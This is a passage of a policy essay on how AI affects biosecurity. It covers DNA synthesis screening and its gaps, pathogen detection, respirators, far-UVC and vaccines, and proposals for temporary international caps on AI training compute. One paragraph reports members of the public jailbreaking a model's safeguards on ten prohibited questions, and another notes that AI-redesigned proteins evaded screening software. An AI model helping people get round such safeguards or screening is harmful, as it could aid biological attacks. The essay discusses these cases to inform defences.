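Physical barriers hold up better. Anyone with a design still has to turn it into genetic material and then into a virus, and a cheaper or better model does not supply the DNA, equipment or premises. But this barrier isn't permanent, because laboratory work can be automated. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the material cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. If automated laboratories take over more of the work, their owners will need to check customers much as DNA suppliers do.

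### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online from companies that make it and ship it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that to screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Under the US health department's guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers should also verify who will ultimately use a worrying sequence, and everyone who passes it on should keep records.

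Esvelt estimates that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold, but less complete screening would achieve much less. IFP's June 2026 roadmap, *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, proposes that more than 80 percent of companies screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If those two figures held exactly and were independent, a randomly chosen supplier would stop a dangerous order 72 percent of the time, cutting the success rate of a single order by a factor of about 3.6.

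If someone whose order is rejected keeps trying, and approaches five suppliers at random in all, the chance that at least one would fill the order is 81 percent (1 − 0.72^5), but the chance that none would notice anything is less than 0.2 percent (0.28^5). Screening therefore protects far better if a supplier that rejects an order also tells the police, and if the police act before another supplier ships. IFP also wants companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers are lax, so that buyers can't go straight to them.

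Suppliers also have to keep their screening software current. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and partner organizations reported in *Science* that, in computer tests, this software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. They did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The companies that make the software had shipped fixes by the time the paper appeared. The fixes were ready in time because the researchers told the companies first, only a few companies maintained the software, and nothing had to be installed in hospitals or power plants.

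Such repairs need steady funding, which a one-time certificate doesn't provide. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA screening, now thinks many current procedures may be inadequate without further updates because AI systems have become better at carrying out tasks on their own. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) add that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of new methods for joining short pieces of DNA. They accept that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

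### The law at the end of 2026

Scientists have long known about the danger. In 2002, researchers made poliovirus from chemicals, and private organizations began working on safeguards (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use in the United States was voluntary for about two decades.

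Voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage. Screening takes time and money, so competitors that skip it can offer lower prices and faster delivery, as Beal and Alexanian (2025) describe in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. This helps explain why manufacturers have asked for regulation. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

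On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set in an executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep their records for at least eight years. The software also sends reports to the FBI or other federal authorities.

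The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and a single violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

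Congress could extend screening to all buyers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, calls screening a short-term "stopgap" while the government builds a fuller system, which is close to Esvelt's reason for delay. A House bill has a similar aim, but neither had become law by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in 2027 and give Commerce a year to write binding rules.

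The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. It would create common rules for screening and reporting on certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. PharmaSource expects lawmakers to adopt it in late 2026 or 2027 and the rules to apply from 2027 or 2028 (*The European Biotech Act explained*). The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), which advises EU lawmakers, would also require licenses for people who receive products of concern, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

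In October 2024 the British government published guidance that asks suppliers to screen orders but does not require them to. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists Britain, the EU and New Zealand as pursuing efforts similar to the American one. An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, also exists, but *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) notes that it gives few details on screening and that uptake varies.

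### Who can still buy without a check

The American policy works through research grants, so it does not reach privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both grant recipients and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is a serious weakness against small actors such as terrorist groups, which do not rely on federal grants.

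Other gaps concern what the rules cover. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes objections that Esvelt and two other specialists gave to *Science*. Esvelt welcomes the policy but worries about sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides, which suppliers do not have to check. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace the many older ones, but the government does not require it. She adds that scientists can alter pathogens in many ways without starting from synthetic DNA.

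Enforcement may also be weak. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers, and its duties depend on funding that may not arrive. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time. A later president could also change the policy without Congress.

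Buyers can also turn to suppliers abroad. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers and argues for putting screening on the agenda of US-Chinese talks on AI. It expects screening to meet less resistance than limits on AI itself, because DNA suppliers would bear the cost and neither government has a strong reason to object. Hopkins suggests that if foreign companies have to screen to sell to American customers, many may find it simplest to screen everyone. Suppliers that sell nothing in the United States would not have this incentive.

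Sentinel Bio has begun a program on other points where an attacker needs outside help, including companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to report warning signs to the police. They think their goals require securing benchtop machines, but as far as they can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time."

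### Detecting a pathogen that nobody expected

Screening can fail, and it does nothing about natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents. The next part of Esvelt's plan is to detect a new pathogen while few people have it. With ordinary tests, a laboratory must know which virus it is looking for. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or swabs from travelers, and analysts look for any sequence that becomes more common from week to week. Esvelt argues that this can reliably detect every biological threat that spreads exponentially, including one that an attacker has designed to be unfamiliar.

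Suppose an attack infects 100 people and infections double every four days. There are about 3,200 infections after 20 days and about 102,000 after 40, so a system that raises the alarm on day 20 instead of day 40 leaves health officials with one thirty-second as many infections to deal with. If a system needs a fixed number of fragments of the new virus to notice it, ten times as much sequencing would find it at a tenth of the infections, or about 13 days earlier.

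The price of sequencing has dropped exponentially, so a given budget pays for a more sensitive system every year, and one sewage sample can cover thousands of people who never visit a doctor. Sewage sequencing is most valuable for an infection that spreads for a long time without symptoms, as HIV did for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. It is less useful when the illness is severe and quick, because hospitals will soon notice it anyway. It also cannot find an agent that does not spread between people. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed 5, but there was no growing epidemic for a sewage system to detect.

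Health agencies in many countries began testing sewage during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly for viruses they already knew. To detect unfamiliar ones, they would have to add sequencing capacity, analysts who can pick out a dangerous organism from the thousands of harmless ones in any sample, and an official with the authority to act on an alarm. The laboratory methods exist, so agencies mainly need staff, contracts and agreed procedures. Early detection does little good unless people have some way to stop the spread.

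### Protection that works against any airborne virus

Esvelt aims to eliminate the virus in an outbreak while food, water, power, policing and healthcare continue. A disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number, *R*, would normally be 3, protective measures have to prevent more than 1 − 1/3, or about 67 percent, of transmission. Two independent measures that each stop half would prevent 75 percent and bring *R* down to 0.75. If *R* were 8, protective measures would have to prevent more than 87.5 percent, and three such measures would only keep the number of new infections steady.

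This calculation is optimistic because people also infect each other at home, where workplace equipment doesn't protect them. But the measures don't have to be perfect, and they don't require knowing in advance which virus will spread.

#### Protective equipment

A good respirator filters out airborne particles whatever they carry. Esvelt wants one for every essential worker and favors powered models, in which a fan pushes filtered air to the wearer. He thinks people will wear them for long shifts only if they are comfortable, and that manufacturers must first prove them reliable. In 2022 he judged that even the best-prepared countries lacked enough protective equipment for most key personnel. During 2020, hospitals in rich countries had to ration and reuse disposable masks because factories could not expand output as fast as the virus spread.

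The cost of respirators for essential workers depends heavily on the type. In a country with 20 million essential workers, reusable masks with replaceable filters would cost $600 million at an assumed $30 each, and powered respirators would cost $10 billion at an assumed $500 each, before training and spare parts. Given that difference, it seems sensible for a government to buy simple reusable masks for all of these workers now, and to buy powered respirators first for hospitals and for the people who keep the power and water running.

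Existing factories can fill an order for masks over months if it comes before an outbreak. Once one starts, every country wants the same equipment. Someone also has to fit the masks to their wearers and store them near workplaces, because a stockpile in a distant warehouse may not arrive in time.

#### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation and filters reduce the amount of virus people inhale in a shared room. Esvelt emphasizes far-UVC lamps most, which emit a shorter wavelength than ordinary germicidal ultraviolet lamps. Ordinary lamps can injure skin and eyes, but far-UVC light barely penetrates past their outermost layers. He writes that overhead far-UVC fixtures can reduce pathogens in the air and on surfaces by more than 90 percent in seconds, and that the light appears to be harmless to people.

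The lamps' safety is not yet certain, and a government that put them in schools would expose children to them for years. Regulators will want long-term evidence before they approve wide use. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them need adequate ventilation. The reduction in a room's virus levels is also a poor guide to how many infections the lamps would prevent across a city.

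The lamps work without anyone having to recognize an outbreak or change their behavior. They would also reduce colds and influenza in ordinary years, which gives building owners a reason to pay for them. At an assumed $500 per fixture and four fixtures per room, equipping a million rooms would cost $2 billion. Few buildings have the lamps today, and installing them widely would require agreed safety limits, larger factories and electricians in every district. Owners also usually wait until they renovate to make such changes. Portable filters are easier to introduce because a school can buy one and plug it in.

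#### Faster vaccines

Vaccines teach the immune system to recognize a particular pathogen, so developers cannot finish one until they have identified the pathogen. In 2020 the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine came about eleven months after the coronavirus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days.

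Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that even 100 days could be much too slow. In the 100 days after scientists first sequenced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, he said, it infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States. An attacker who released a virus at several airports at once would give it a further head start.

In the example above, if health officials started work on a vaccine at 3,200 infections, there would be time for 25 more doublings before it was ready. That many doublings would produce more infections than there are people, so the epidemic would have run most of its course by then. If masks and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time from 4 days to 20, there would be only 5 more doublings, and about 102,000 infections when the vaccine arrived. Protective measures limit infections until a vaccine is ready, and a faster vaccine shortens the time people have to spend under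 them.

Standby factories, trial procedures agreed in advance and prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses would shorten the wait for a vaccine. They take years to set up and need continued funding when there is no outbreak.

### Which measures fit a buffer of one to three years

Toner judges that the buffer for known pathogens began around April 2025. A one-year buffer would already be over, while a three-year buffer would end around April 2028. The table compares these dates with those for DNA screening.

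| Screening measure | Expected date | Months after April 2025 | Inside a three-year buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy for federally funded buyers in full force | October 2027 | 30 | Yes |
| Binding US rules for all suppliers, if Congress acts early in 2027 | Early 2028 | About 34 | Barely, and only without a long phase-in |
| EU rules apply | 2027 to 2028 | 21 to 44 | Uncertain |
| The field's targets of 80 percent coverage and 90 percent accuracy | 2030 | 57 or more | No |

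Screening is one of the most mature controls in biosecurity, with working software and support from the industry it regulates. Even so, it needs most of a three-year buffer to cover part of one country's market. Officials should therefore be wary of plans that assume a new control can go from proposal to enforcement in a year. Developers can, however, update existing screening software within months of learning about a weakness.

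Physical protections have no comparable timetable, so the next table is a judgment based on the steps each protection requires. It assumes government funding from the first day.

| Protection | What a one-year start could deliver | What a three-year start could deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Simple reusable masks for health and utility workers | Masks for all essential workers, and powered models for the most exposed |
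| Untargeted sequencing | Monitoring at major airports and in some large cities | A national network with trained analysts |
| Cleaner indoor air | Portable filters in hospitals and care homes | Far-UVC in priority buildings, if regulators accept the safety evidence |
| Vaccines | Reserved factory capacity and agreed trial procedures | Prototypes against a few virus families |

Respirators are the best purchase for a government that has wasted part of its buffer, because they already exist, work against every airborne pathogen, and require no new law to buy. Sequencing comes next because it also relies on existing methods, although officials need time to learn which alarms to trust.

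Far-UVC lamps in most public buildings, vaccine factories on permanent standby and secure benchtop machines in every laboratory would probably take more than three years, so work on them has to start before any test shows that a model is dangerous. A government can justify starting early because the lamps and factories also help against natural epidemics. The same argument doesn't apply to replacing old benchtop machines, which does nothing for public health in ordinary years. The owners of these machines have no reason to give them up early unless someone pays, and the American policy leaves that to the manufacturers.

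## How much time a temporary limit on compute could buy

Some of the strongest defenses against a pandemic would take more than three years to build, which may be longer than the adaptation buffer. Governments could lengthen the buffer by temporarily limiting the computing power that developers use for AI. The main proposals differ in what they would limit and who would have to agree, and steadily improving algorithms are a problem for all of them.

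### Four ways to set the limit

In the strictest plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. Governments would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and restrict research into better algorithms. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task), but Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce misuse as well.

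The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, well below the compute used to train leading models. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run of that size costs around a million dollars, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. MIRI would limit compute instead of capability because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so any threshold is a gamble.

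In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes leaving developers alone until an emergency, when governments could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent. Manufacturers would equip industrial AI chips with a component that lets them run only if they receive three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down one country's chips and leave another's running. The limit would affect only chips with this component, so manufacturers would have to start installing it years before the emergency.

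Another design starts from breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from the permitted capability level to a dangerous one. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A proposal from September 2026 would similarly set AI limits to give a breakout time of two to three years. Under the proposal, AI counts as dangerous if it can do AI research without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. The target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict, and it is meant to leave governments at least a year to react even if the estimate is badly wrong.

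Breakout time depends on the permitted models and the number of chips each country holds. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. A country that quit the agreement with 1,600 such chips would therefore need two years to train the model, and one with 16,000 would need about ten weeks. If better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold, 1,600 chips could also train it in about ten weeks.

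The comparison with Iran is imperfect because a good AI model helps researchers build its successor, whereas enriching one kilogram of uranium does not make the next kilogram easier. The September proposal would therefore keep the permitted level well below the dangerous one. Under the proposal, companies may have to delete the weights of their strongest models, including GPT-6. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the authority could lower the permitted level again, but never below the level of the best open-weight model, because nobody can delete all the copies.

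A forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, concentrates on what the United States could do alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways to slow American developers:

- Companies pause all training and use their chips only to serve customers.
- Companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves about 5 percent for making models more capable.
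- Companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- Independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Companies would gain little by passing off ordinary development as safety work, because they would have to publish the safety research and competitors could use it. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with people losing control of AI, but its plan would also slow the spread of AI to small actors, because foreign companies would have weaker American models to copy.

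| Design | Who would have to take part | Time it aims to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly decades |
| Buterin's switch | Chip manufacturers and three international bodies | One to two years |
| Limit based on breakout time | The United States and China, then others | At least two to three years between a violation and a dangerous model |
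| Options from the AI Futures Project | The US government | About a year, after which China would catch up |

### How long a cap would hold

A cap on training compute delays a given capability until better algorithms reduce the compute it needs to the level of the cap. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24, the requirement has to fall a hundredfold. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes ln(100)/ln(*r*) years.

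Three of the rates in the table come from the range of published estimates. The fourth, 1.5-fold, assumes that governments succeed in restricting research. The last column compares the cap with no cap. Without a cap, a leading company could train the model immediately, and an open-weight equivalent might follow four to seven months later, the lag AISI measured for hacking.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough | Years gained compared with no cap |
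|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 22.7 | 10.8 to 11.0 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Negotiations would use up some of this time, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. MIRI envisions its agreement taking effect in one to two years. At 3-fold yearly progress, a cap that started in two years would block the model for another 2.2 years. At 20-fold progress, the compute needed to train the model would fall below 10^24 FLOP before the cap started. A company could also train the model at full size during the talks, unless companies held back voluntarily.

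Once the compute needed to train the capability drops below the cap, training it costs about a million dollars. Many companies and universities could afford that, and perhaps a wealthy criminal group could too. Governments could keep lowering the cap to prevent this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a new model matches an earlier one's test performance with less compute.

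If progress is 20-fold per year, the panel would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within about 18 months. MIRI set its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists and other ordinary users would not cross it by accident. A ban at or below that level would therefore begin to affect people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

A cap on training compute also does not stop people from getting better results from a permitted model by letting it work longer on each problem.

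### Whether algorithms improve when compute is frozen

The durations in the table are calculated as if a cap did not affect the pace of algorithmic progress. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap could slow that progress and stay effective for longer.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, July 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training improvements found in the open models Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of 8 H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of them. A quarter of the 36 took almost no compute to test because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

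Barnett's estimates cover only the experiments in published papers, so they leave out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Researchers short of compute might also learn to do more with less, but new improvements are taking more compute each year. If the trend continues, the typical improvement that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028. Caps near that level might then slow progress, although MIRI's limit applies to a single training run, while Barnett added up all the runs in each paper.

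Counting improvements also treats small and large ones as equal. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied whether improvements help at every scale or mainly in large training runs. In their experiments with small language models, three improvements that help at every scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. They estimate that the Transformer, which needs a lot of compute to show its advantage, cuts compute needs by a factor of 20 to 50.

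*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the same team's work and suggests that improvements that depend on large compute account for perhaps 99 percent of past gains. If so, a cap might allow half the improvements but block most of the benefit. This evidence comes from models far smaller than today's. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that companies might spot the large improvements by extrapolating from small experiments. Josephson replies that experiments the leading companies call small now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get.

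Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. If *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *E* is the compute available for experiments, their equation is

*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. When compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a level proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency.

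If *E* stays constant, the equation gives *A*(*t*) = (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β), where *g* is the growth rate when the freeze begins and *A* starts at 1. Efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year before the freeze. A hundredfold gain would take 4.2 years at that pace, but under the freeze it would take about 16 years if β is 0.5 and about 90 years if β is 1.

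These values for β are examples, and the forecast depends on the assumption that neither people nor AI systems can make up for missing compute with more or better research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. Their experiments test how performance rises with training compute, so they provide little evidence about what limits research. The assumption becomes less likely to hold as AI systems do more of the research.

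A cap on single training runs also does not limit the total compute available for experiments, so a company with 100,000 chips could still run thousands of small tests at once. MIRI therefore wants to restrict the research too. Monitors would check that approved training runs use only algorithms from before the agreement, and governments would rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

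Nobody has tried such a ban on this scale, so the slowdown to 1.5-fold progress a year is a hopeful assumption. If progress slowed only to 2-fold a year, the cap would hold for 6.6 years, still much longer than without the research limits.

### What a cap leaves alone

A cap on new training runs does not limit capabilities that have already spread, such as GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. The draft treaty would explicitly allow people to keep using older models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. It would also allow post-training of up to 10^23 FLOP, so developers could still improve existing models somewhat.

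Distillation creates a similar problem, because the smaller model's own training may stay below the limit. Regulators would need to decide whether the compute the larger model used to generate the training text counts toward the limit. MIRI accepts that the rules for counting FLOP still need work.

Small groups of chips are hard to find. The draft treaty would require monitoring for clusters as small as 16 H100s, but MIRI thinks governments probably couldn't do this reliably. MIRI finds it somewhat reassuring that 16 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, since someone might notice a run that long. A government or company might also train a prohibited model in secret, which becomes harder to detect as the compute required falls.

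A cap therefore helps most with capabilities that no developer has reached yet. It could delay an open-weight model that reliably guides novices through making a virus, if none exists when the cap starts. It is much less useful against the hacking abilities that spread in 2026.

### What happens when the cap lifts

Companies can keep building data centers during a cap, so they may have far more compute when it ends than when it began. They could then train much stronger models almost immediately, a possibility researchers call an overhang.

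AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two extreme cases. In one, developers immediately catch up to where they would have been without the cap once it ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so the cap delays progress by its full length. If chips and algorithms together normally multiply developers' effective compute by 6 each year, full catch-up after a three-year cap would be a 216-fold jump, or three years of progress, in a single training run.

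The truth probably lies between these cases. Developers learn from each generation of models, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 the year before. A company under a cap would miss that experience, as well as the revenue and research help from the larger models it couldn't train.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses while its compute keeps growing. The pause exposes the company to the risks of its current model for longer, but once it resumes, it moves through later levels faster and spends less time exposed to the risks of each. In the worked example, a pause reduces total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and increases it if it starts later. This result assumes that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If danger rises faster than that, a rapid catch-up could make pauses more harmful.

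A rebound could leave defenders facing several dangerous capabilities at once. Developers held back by the same cap would reach them at about the same time, and if one published its weights, small actors would gain those capabilities too. Defenders who still needed a year to finish a defense when the cap lifted might have only a few months.

Lifting a cap gradually would reduce the jump that follows. AI Impacts recommends that governments decide in advance what will follow a cap, such as a limit that rises slowly or safety tests for large training runs. Raising a cap a hundredfold over two years, for example, would mean multiplying it by about 1.8 every three months. Regulators could stop after any step if testers found a capability that defenders weren't ready for.

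### When governments should lift a cap

Most proposals cover how to start a limit in more detail than how to end one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for how a country can leave early.

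Finke rated possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit. The table gives four of them, with his ratings of how accurately each tracks the danger and how easily governments could verify it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers can prepare to rush ahead on that date |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Safety under a cap is weak evidence of safety without one |
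| Countries create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
| Research and society become better prepared | High | Medium | Governments and experts may disagree about how much is enough |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-built large AI data center. The notice would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement was catching up.

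The cap may stop being effective before the five-year term ends. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep a capability that initially takes 10^26 FLOP out of reach for five years only if the compute needed for it fell by no more than about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than almost all recent estimates. Finke acknowledges that a compute limit alone won't stop AI from improving. The organization would therefore need the power to tighten the limit during the five years, as well as to propose how to relax it.

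For misuse by small actors, governments could tie the exit to particular defenses. Some useful conditions would be:

- Hospitals and utilities install urgent security patches well before open-weight models usually match the closed model that found the flaws.
- Every DNA supplier in the participating countries screens its orders, and suppliers catch nearly all the dangerous sequences in unannounced tests.
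- Essential workers have respirators that fit them, stored close to where they work.
- Health agencies can detect an unfamiliar virus early and have agreed what they will do about it.

Inspectors could check most of these defenses by counting equipment or running drills, which is easier than judging whether researchers have learned to control superintelligence. The required level of defense would depend on the AI capability. A stronger hacking model calls for faster patching, and respirators are needed only for a biological capability.

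Safeguards inside the models would be a weaker condition. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system answer ten prohibited questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developer invited the public to try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Even safeguards that held up perfectly would offer little protection once a developer published the weights.

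At 20-fold yearly progress, the cap would fail after about 18 months unless governments tightened it. That could be long enough to prepare the quickest defenses, such as simple masks, but not those that take more than three years. A government that won't lift the cap until the slower defenses are ready has to be able to keep it effective for years, so its choice of exit conditions depends on how well it can restrict research.

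### What the delay costs

The most obvious drawback of a cap is that it would delay the benefits of better AI, including new medicines and the defensive tools that Buterin wants to build. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with losses for industry and financial markets. Their treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. Regulators would have to enforce the limits of each exception.

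Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-year cap on compute costs 0.5 percent of a year's world output and a catastrophe would cost 20 percent. The cap is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. Some of that reduction would come from the delay, and the rest from whatever defenses people build during it.

Caps would also concentrate power. Under the draft treaty, a council led by the United States and China would decide who could train what. Companies that already owned models above the limit could keep selling them, while new competitors could not train at the same scale. With Buterin's switch, any one of the three international bodies could stop every chip in the system by refusing to sign, although it could not use the switch to favor a particular country or company.

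The AI Futures Project points out that a government could punish a company it disliked by pressing for a high risk estimate, while a rule about shares of compute is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every large developer and outsiders can check it more easily. But trustworthy risk estimates would let a government restrict only the activities that create danger. A country with weak institutions should probably prefer the rule about compute shares.

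A delay is also wasted if nobody uses it to build defenses. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That is a reason to pause only when governments are ready to mobilize. If they wasted the delay and the rebound after the limit ended were strong, society might face several new dangers at once.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two" in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By then, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down and did not propose a particular cap.

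The United States probably could not gain that much time alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models and would slow down too. It thinks the government could start a pause with almost no preparation and speed up again if China came close to overtaking. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement that included China but not other countries might last a couple of years.

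Even an international cap at 10^24 FLOP would gain two years before a capability that initially requires 10^26 FLOP could be trained only if that requirement fell by no more than about 6-fold a year. If it fell 20-fold a year, the gain would be about one year. Two years is therefore a plausible goal, but probably only with limits on research or repeated cuts to the cap.

The US-China talks have not reached that subject. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House and the Chinese government used almost the same words to describe the dialogue they agreed on in September, calling it a chance "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The statements quoted in the article do not mention limits on compute, chips or research.

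On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Shared tests could help the two countries agree on which capabilities are dangerous, and they would need to agree on that before setting a breakout time. But they would also have to count each other's chips, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.
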